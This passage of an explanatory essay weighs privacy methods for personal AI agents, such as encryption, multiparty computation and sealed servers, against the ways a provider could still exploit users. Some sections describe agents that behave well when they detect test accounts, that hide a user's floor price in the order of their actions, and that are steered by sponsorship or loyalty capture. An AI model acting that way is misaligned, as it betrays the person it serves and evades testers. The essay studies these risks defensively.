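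Repetition is a problem here too, because the provider can look for the value that appears in every request. Suppose there are 20 plausible floors, and each request contains the true one and four false ones that the software picks at random for each request. After three requests, the expected number of false floors that have appeared every time is 19 × (4/19)³, or about 0.18.

### Eleven noisy reports

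The same thing happens when the software gives false answers at random. For example, whether Hanneke accepts worse offers late at night is a fixed trait with a yes-or-no answer. Each time a prompt has to mention it, the software gives the true answer with 70% probability and the false one with 30%. A provider that believes a single report is right 70% of the time, so Hanneke can plausibly deny that the report is true.

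If the software makes a new random choice for each prompt, the provider can count the reports and go with the majority. For 11 reports, the majority is right if at least six are true, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* reports are true.

| Reports | Majority is right |
|---|---|
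| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 25 | 98% |

Each report has a differential privacy parameter *ε* of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so eleven reports have a total *ε* of about 9.3. Dividing the prompts between competing providers helps less than it might seem, since 22 reports split evenly between two companies still leave each with 11.

The software could instead choose an answer once and repeat it every time. The provider would then stay 70% sure, however many prompts it received. But in 30% of cases the agent would have false information about its user for as long as she used it. Related facts could also reveal the truth. A log of the contracts she accepted at 11.20 at night would reveal the trait even if the software reported nothing.

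Results for single prompts, such as PromptPET's, do not carry over to a personal agent, because an agent sends thousands of prompts about one person whose habits change slowly.

### Homomorphic encryption

Hanneke could encrypt the prompt instead of disguising it, and use homomorphic encryption to let the provider compute on it without decrypting it. In a simplified example, she wants a server to add 9 and 5 without learning either number. She picks two secret random numbers, 412 and 233, and sends 9 + 412 = 421 and 5 + 233 = 238. The server adds these and returns 659. She subtracts 412 + 233 = 645 and gets 14. If she draws the secret numbers from a large enough range, the server learns practically nothing about the 9 or the 5.

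Real schemes also have to multiply, and they use one secret key for everything. CKKS, the scheme used in most recent work on language models, hides long lists of numbers inside polynomials and returns approximate results. It allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to run a slow operation called bootstrapping to allow more, so the server runs it regularly. Language models also contain functions that CKKS cannot compute, such as the exponentials used to determine which earlier words the model attends to. Engineers replace these functions with polynomials that approximate them closely enough over the expected range of inputs.

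*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server can run a language model on an encrypted prompt. The user's device turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and sends them with a set of public keys. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by the model's unencrypted weights, layer by layer, and returns an encrypted result that only the user's key can decrypt. The provider still learns that the user sent a request, how long the prompt was and how long the computation took. The researchers assume that the server follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can, and they do not cover a server that deliberately computes something else.

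Encrypted processing has sped up quickly. Fan and colleagues took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, for 128 private tokens and two public ones. The software automatically divides the encrypted work among the processors.

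These times cover only reading the prompt. The model still has to generate its answer one token at a time, with another encrypted computation for each. *Cachemir* (2026) keeps encrypted intermediate results during this stage so that the server doesn't have to start again for every token. The test prompts were also short, at 128 tokens. A prompt with an email thread and several notes might have 4,096. If the time grew only in proportion to length, the eight cards would need 32 × 21.6 seconds, or more than 11 minutes, before the first word of the reply.

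The size of the model is an even bigger obstacle. Llama-3-8B, released in April 2024, scores 30% on the science test in Epoch AI's table, while Qwen 3.6 27B scores 88%. At 4 bits, the Llama model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so Hanneke's graphics card could run it unencrypted in an instant, and could run a much better model too. Homomorphic encryption will be useful to her only when it can handle models too large for her hardware, and the computation it requires grows with model size. The demonstration is convincing, but the method is not yet an alternative to a local agent.

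### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation divides the trust among several computers instead. The user splits each number into random shares, and no single share reveals anything about the number. Suppose Hanneke wants to add 9 and 5, and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. She splits 9 into 731 and 278, which add up to 1,009 and so wrap around to 9. She splits 5 into 640 and 365. Server A receives 731 and 640 and adds them to get 371. Server B receives 278 and 365 and gets 643. Each server receives only random-looking numbers. Hanneke adds 371 and 643 to get 1,014, which wraps around to 14.

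The servers can add without contacting each other, but to multiply or compare they have to exchange masked messages and use up random material prepared in advance. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B this way on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds, with one graphics card for each of the two parties. The run used 160 gigabytes of key material, which the parties cannot reuse, so a hundred such requests a day would need 16 terabytes daily.

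Distance between the parties makes it slower. For BERT-base, a much smaller language model, the researchers measured 1.1 seconds with both parties in the same test setup and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. Two independent companies would probably be closer to the last figure. Older systems were even slower. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check and secure hosted models, reports that PUMA, the first system to handle a model with 7 billion parameters, took about five minutes per generated token using three parties.

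The method depends on the servers not colluding. If A and B compare what they received, they can add 731 and 278 and read the 9. Nothing in the mathematics prevents this, and Hanneke would see no sign of it. If her provider runs both servers, or owns the company that runs the other one, she is protected only by a policy limit. Her protection is considerably stronger if the second server belongs to a competitor in another country, or to a non-profit with its own reputation to protect, though a merger or two court orders could still bring the shares together. Ma and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol and that somebody prepares the random material honestly.

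A user can install a local model or a prompt scrubber without asking anyone, but the provider has to agree to run an encrypted protocol, as *From Models to Services* points out. A provider that earns money from what it learns about users has little reason to pay for expensive computation that stops it from learning. Ma and colleagues add that hidden prompts make abuse harder to monitor, and suggest access controls, rate limits and checks at the point where the results are revealed.

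Merbaum and colleagues avoid most of the heavy cryptography by having the user's device do part of the work. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large public tables of weights. The user's device adds a random mask to each list, the server multiplies the masked list by the weights, and the device subtracts the mask's effect from the result. For example, with a single weight of 3, a value of 9 and a mask of 50, the server receives 59 and returns 177, and the device subtracts 3 × 50 = 150 to get 27. For a full table, calculating the mask's effect would normally take as much work as the original multiplication, so the researchers build masks from a few columns of a table prepared in advance, which means removing them takes little computation.

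The private mode hardly increases the server's own work, and it can run models of up to 72 billion parameters. But the device and the server have to exchange messages for each multiplication. If a model had 80 layers with four exchanges each, and an exchange took 10 milliseconds, Hanneke would wait 3.2 seconds for every token. The researchers consider the private mode practical over very fast connections, such as those inside a data centre, where a small sealed processor passes most of its work to ordinary ones. This could make sealed servers cheaper, but Hanneke would again have to trust the sealed hardware.

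### Federated learning

Federated learning addresses training rather than everyday use. The provider sends a model to many devices. Each device trains it on local data and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights, which the provider averages. Hanneke's emails stay on her laptop, but the update it sends depends on them.

For a very simple model, the update can reveal the data completely. Suppose the model predicts whether she accepts an offer from the hour, 23, and the rate, 9, by multiplying each by a weight and adding a constant. If its prediction is off by 0.2, the corrections to the two weights are proportional to 0.2 × 23 = 4.6 and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and the correction to the constant is proportional to 0.2. The provider can recover the hour and the rate by dividing each weight's correction by the constant's correction. Recovering the data is much harder with a large model and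 many examples per update, but it is sometimes still possible.

Providers can use secret sharing to add up the updates of thousands of users without anyone seeing an individual update, and can add noise for differential privacy. They still learn from the average what works on people like Hanneke, which is the purpose of the training.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Hidden from the provider | Speed | Quality | Remaining trust |
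|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local agent | Prompts, memory and logs | About 22 tokens a second on good home hardware | Roughly 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted models | The software on the device and the user's own upkeep |
| Local memory, hosted model | Notes that no prompt has needed yet | Normal | Best available | The provider, for everything in the prompts |
| Rewritten prompts | Some facts in a single prompt, fewer over time | 11.6 seconds extra per prompt with PromptPET | Somewhat lower | The provider not to compare prompts |
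| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and answers, but not their timing or the prompt's length | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight cards | Small models only | The cryptography, the user's software and a server that follows the protocol |
| Multiparty computation | The same, as long as the servers stay separate | 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens, plus preparation | Small models only | At least one server not to collude |
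| Federated learning | Raw training data, but not what the updates reveal | Does not apply to answering requests | Depends on the training and the added noise | The provider to combine updates as promised |

These methods work best together. Hanneke could use a local model for everything that involves her fees and send a hosted model only questions that any translator might ask, such as the usual term for a part of a gearbox. A small program would have to sort the requests, and any private request it misclassified would go to the provider. But a good home computer can already handle the few emails and pages of notes involved in negotiating one contract, and the difficult technical questions that need the best model rarely depend on what terms she would accept.

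## What a provider can still do without reading the data

Local storage, encryption and sealed servers can all keep Hanneke's notes away from the provider's staff. But her agent still has to use the notes, and the provider writes the agent's software unless she runs software of her own choosing. Even if nobody else learns what the notes contain, the agent may not use them for her benefit, and the provider could profit from them at her expense.

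### A ranking rule inside the sealed server

Suppose Hanneke's agent runs on a sealed server that works exactly as advertised. As in the earlier commission example, the agency that offers her less money pays her provider more, €400 instead of €120. For each offer *o* and hour *t*, the provider's ranking program computes

*V*(*o*, *t*) = *c*(*o*) × P(accept | *o*, *t*),

where *c* is the commission and P is the chance that she accepts the offer if she sees it alone. The program estimates that chance from her notes, then shows her the offer with the highest value at the best hour and holds the other back until the next day. With invented probabilities, the values are:

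| Offer | Shown at 10.00 | Shown at 23.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents a word, €120 commission | 0.80 × €120 = €96 | 0.90 × €120 = €108 |
| 10 cents a word, €400 commission | 0.25 × €400 = €100 | 0.70 × €400 = €280 |

The program therefore waits until 11.20 p.m. and shows her the worse offer. If she accepts, the server reports only that the second agency has closed a contract for €5,000. No employee has seen her notes, and the rule mentions neither Hanneke nor late evenings. Remote attestation also succeeds, because this is the approved program. *Trust & Threat Model*, published by the chip maker NVIDIA, lists malicious software from the model provider and logging by the application itself among the things the company's sealed hardware does not prevent.

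Advertising companies have already designed systems that use a private profile on a seller's behalf. In Google's *Protected Audience*, the browser stores a user's interest groups and runs advertisers' bidding code on the device. Google's *Bidding and Auction services* proposed moving that computation to trusted execution environments in the cloud, because some devices were too slow. The browser company Brave describes using data that never leaves the device to infer what people intend to buy. ObliviAd, an older design summarised in *PrivateFetch* (2021), sends an encrypted profile to sealed hardware that selects the ads. These systems expose less than ordinary tracking, and they show ads openly. But *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cautions that such designs address the objection about confidentiality but may not address wider political concerns about tracking.

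Under agency law, the ranking rule is a problem even if Hanneke never notices it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent with secret instructions to prefer certain sellers. The user gets her item within her budget, but the agent has passed over a lower price, and agency law counts the lost benefit as a harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm, and that correcting a system's outputs does not remove the conflict while the developer keeps both its conflicting interest and its control. Sealing a server has the same limitation, because the provider can no longer see the data but still controls the program.

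A seal does make some kinds of disloyalty harder. A curious employee can't look up Hanneke's floor, and a company that wants to exploit it has to write a rule into software that others may inspect. But it can also destroy evidence. Users of Meta's disappearing chats have to place a lot of trust in the AI, according to Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, in Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026). If a chat causes harm, there is no record to investigate. Hanneke's provider could truthfully tell a court that it did not know which offers its program had withheld.

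### Software updates and default settings

Publishing the code is the most direct check on a ranking rule, since a researcher who reads it would find the commission in the formula. Reproducible builds, like Confer's, then let outsiders confirm that the server runs that code. Without such builds, outsiders may be unable to do so. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) tested Venice, an AI service with sealed servers, and found that the gateway that decrypts users' prompts builds its code each time it starts, so the hardware's measurement of the gateway does not identify the exact code that handles the prompts.

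Even a reproducible build would not reveal a preference in the model's weights. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials, asking them for investment recommendations for a fictional company. The models tended to favour the personal interests of the supervisor they reported to, without being told to. The study concerned supervisors inside a company, but extrapolating from it, an agent might favour Hanneke if it treats her as its supervisor, and might not if its standing instructions present the provider as its employer. Published code would also not reveal a list of preferred agencies that the program downloads after it starts.

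An update can turn a program that serves its user into one that works against them. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that Apple's devices communicate only with servers whose software appears in a public log. But an entry in the log helps only if somebody examines it in time. To give reviewers that time, Hanneke's phone could refuse any version that has been public for less than 14 days. If the provider released a new version every week, as Meta does, reviewers would have to examine 52 a year. The delay would also leave known security flaws unfixed for two more weeks, and an exception for urgent fixes would let the provider bypass it.

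Default settings can have a similar effect without any new code. Suppose the agent can notify users of offers immediately or the next morning. Immediate notification is convenient for most people, but it brings Hanneke offers at the hour when she stops comparing them. The provider can choose this default without any information about her, by keeping whichever setting leads to more contracts.

Defaults also affect how many people use a seal. Tech Times reports that when Meta dropped Instagram's little-used encryption, privacy advocates replied that the company had never made it the default and had hidden it behind several steps. Testers can open a new account after every update and publish any default that has changed. These tests would miss a default that was bad from the start, or one that harms only people with Hanneke's habits.

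### Totals, traffic and invoices

A provider can improve its ranking rule without seeing any individual's data. It could give each of two versions to 50,000 freelancers and count the contracts they close. If freelancers close 6,000 contracts with the first version and 7,500 with the second, the provider keeps the second and tries another variation.

*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) proves that any advertising system with even minimal usefulness leaks some information about its audience. In its example, a meal-kit company shows one ad with a toddler and one without. The company learns from the sales figures whether its audience contains many parents, and can then test whether those parents prefer healthy meals. Differential privacy does not prevent such conclusions about groups, and mainly forces the company to run a larger campaign.

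Minimum group sizes, added noise and a cap on the number of experiments would slow this down, but a provider with millions of users can easily run larger tests. Hogan and colleagues suggest that the rules should also depend on how sensitive the audience is, which could mean refusing to release any sales figures for a group such as people in debt.

Traffic records reveal individual habits, because the provider can still see when Hanneke's sealed machine is busy and which services it contacts. If the machine exchanges messages with agencies' servers after eleven at night on 40 evenings, the provider can tell from the timing alone that she negotiates late. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) reports that, since a policy change in March 2026, using WhatsApp's built-in chatbot has also sent Meta usage information and technical logs. The change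 came before Incognito Chat and is not specific to it.

The machine could hide this by sending messages of equal size every half hour, including empty ones, which would delay some replies by up to 30 minutes. The provider would still learn about Hanneke from its invoices, because it needs to know the agency, date and amount to charge commission. After 12 contracts, it has 12 prices that she accepted, and her floor can't be higher than the lowest of them. An independent payment company could collect the commissions and pass on only a monthly total for all users. That would hide her prices, but the provider could still see which ranking rule had earned more.

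### Actions on other websites

An agent reveals part of its user's decision model whenever it acts on that model. If Hanneke's agent searches a marketplace for jobs that pay "at least 9 cents", the marketplace learns the lowest pay she will accept. Her provider learns it too if it owns the marketplace or has a data-sharing agreement with it.

The agent may also reveal the floor while trying to be helpful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a tension between an agent's loyalty to the person it represents and its helpfulness to whoever it is talking to. Developers have mostly trained and tested agents in settings with only a user and some tools, where this tension doesn't arise. If an agency asks what Hanneke would settle for, an agent trained to answer questions might tell it.

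A filter on outgoing data could block messages that contain her floor, and she could approve each message herself. Neither would stop code written to hide the number in an ordinary action. A choice among *N* options can convey log₂ *N* bits of information. If her floor is from 6 to 14 cents, in steps of half a cent, it has 17 possible values, which take about 4.1 bits. An agent can convey 5 bits through its choice of which of 32 job listings to open first. That is enough to reveal her floor, and the filter would detect only a visit to a job listing.

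A small independent program could remove that signal by randomising the order of such visits, but it could not randomise choices that have to depend on her notes, such as which offer to accept.

### Paired test accounts

Testers can also examine the agent's behaviour without reading its code. They could invent two translators with identical fees and correspondence, except that one tends to accept offers late at night, and send both the same offers. If the agent shows the translator with this habit more offers from the provider's partners, it is using the habit against her. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often a partner's offer comes first, the testers would need about 385 offers for each translator, which a consumer organisation could manage.

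The seal makes it harder for the provider's staff to recognise the testers, but the program inside can read the whole account, so it could behave well whenever the history looks too short or too tidy to be real. The comparison would also miss a bias that affects both translators equally. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines one form such a bias could take, in which a shopping agent steers a purchase through the questions it asks. Hanneke's agent might ask whether she wants to settle the matter tonight, rather than what rate she needs. The study used simulated shoppers, so it is evidence that the method is possible but not of how well it works on people.

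Users' satisfaction is a poor check on hidden persuasion. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot concealed its intent, about twice the rate expected by chance. They were about as likely as the other participants to keep their book rather than take a dollar. Open persuasion worked on more people than concealed persuasion did.

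Users can defend themselves better by changing what they ask for. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding an instruction of about 30 tokens to the user's prompt removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. Hanneke could similarly ask for a table of every offer, but it won't include offers that the ranking program withholds from the language model.

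### Safety monitoring in a sealed system

The same seal that protects Hanneke also protects someone planning an attack. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, many people would consider it reckless to make a provider unable to warn the police. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, acknowledges that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm, even though it is a party to the conversation. Social Media Today's *Meta adds incognito AI chats to WhatsApp* raises the less dramatic problem of wrong health advice that nobody at the company would discover. A provider that can't read the data would also struggle to find abuse visible only across many accounts, like the spam network that Anthropic found with Clio.

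Supporters of sealing reply that many checks can run inside the server or on the user's device. According to the Associated Press' *Meta launches WhatsApp ‘incognito’ mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026), WhatsApp head Will Cathcart said that Incognito Chat will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting with them. Christakis and Swire concede that filters in sealed systems miss ambiguous requests, dangerous intentions disguised as fiction, and harmful requests spread over many messages. Filters in unsealed systems miss these too, but a human reviewer there may catch some of them.

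Sealed hardware could make compliance with safety rules easier to verify. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI-risk non-profit MIRI, discusses requiring every use of a model to pass through safety filters and audit logging. A regulator could then use attestation to confirm that the filters were running, which outsiders cannot do for most chatbots today.

A filter that only refuses requests can't send help to a user in danger or warn a possible victim. To do that, the sealed server would have to be able to release a conversation when a classifier's score passes some threshold. Opponents object that a provider or government could later lower the threshold or add categories. After Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud with known images of child abuse, critics likewise warned that governments could demand additions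 to the list. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. In Hanneke's case, a single yes-or-no alert could reveal that she negotiates late at night.

The provider could publish the list of categories that its classifiers flag and require a second organisation's key to open a flagged conversation. Outsiders would then notice if the provider added a category for tired freelancers. They might not notice that a classifier for financial fraud also flags people who are short of money, because its behaviour depends on weights that the provider may keep private.

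These dangers are difficult to weigh against the benefits of monitoring because the companies publish so little about it. OpenAI declined to say how many users it had reported to the police, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. Christakis and Swire point out that police also have other sources, such as location records and device data. These help mainly once somebody is already under suspicion. Refusals inside the seal seem clearly worthwhile, since they reveal nothing to the provider. Alerts sent outside the seal are harder to justify until providers show how often their referrals prevent violence and how often they are mistaken.

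### Why a provider might seal itself out

Meta presents Incognito Chat as a response to what users want. Cathcart told reporters that "it doesn't always feel like you should have to share the information" behind sensitive questions with AI companies. There are also legal advantages. The more carefully a provider monitors its users, the more evidence it creates for someone who later sues it for failing to act, as Christakis and Swire observe. Sealing would also spare it disputes like the one over ChatGPT logs, in which the demand grew from 20 million conversations to more than 100 million within three months, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

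Providers also want to protect their models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, covers the confidentiality of both users' data and the model. If a server decrypts the weights only inside the seal, a thief has to break the seal to steal them. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives this as one reason for its prediction, made with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer sealed services by mid-2027. Providers have this motive whether or not users care about privacy, but a provider could protect its weights this way and still let its staff read the prompts.

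A provider that doesn't read the data mainly loses training data and advertising income. Christakis and Swire guess that Meta will make up for the missing conversations with public, licensed and synthetic data, and with chats that users choose to report. These sources are weaker substitutes for a personal agent's records, which show what people wanted and which offers they took.

OpenAI currently earns so little from advertising per user that giving it up would cost the company little. If it meets its reported target for 2030, the loss would then be about $7 a month for each weekly user. Sealing the accounts of subscribers who see no ads would cost no advertising income. A provider could also keep some of its advertising income by choosing ads inside the seal, as Brave does inside its browser. This would make sealing more attractive to the provider but less useful to Hanneke.

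There is little direct evidence of what people would pay for a sealed agent. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information. Only 5% accepted the sale or sharing of their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. But people can state such preferences in a survey without having to pay for them.

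In a 2013 experiment, the economists Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other card. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about one in ten of the others gave up $2 for anonymity. If people value a sealed agent in the same way, many would keep a seal that came by default, but few would pay extra to add one.

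Meta's Incognito Chat is a separate mode that users have to select. Meta uses ordinary conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads, so it loses useful information when people choose Incognito Chat, but only from those people. If Muse were sealed by default, Meta would lose much more, because the seal would cover the purchases and negotiations of every user who didn't change the setting.
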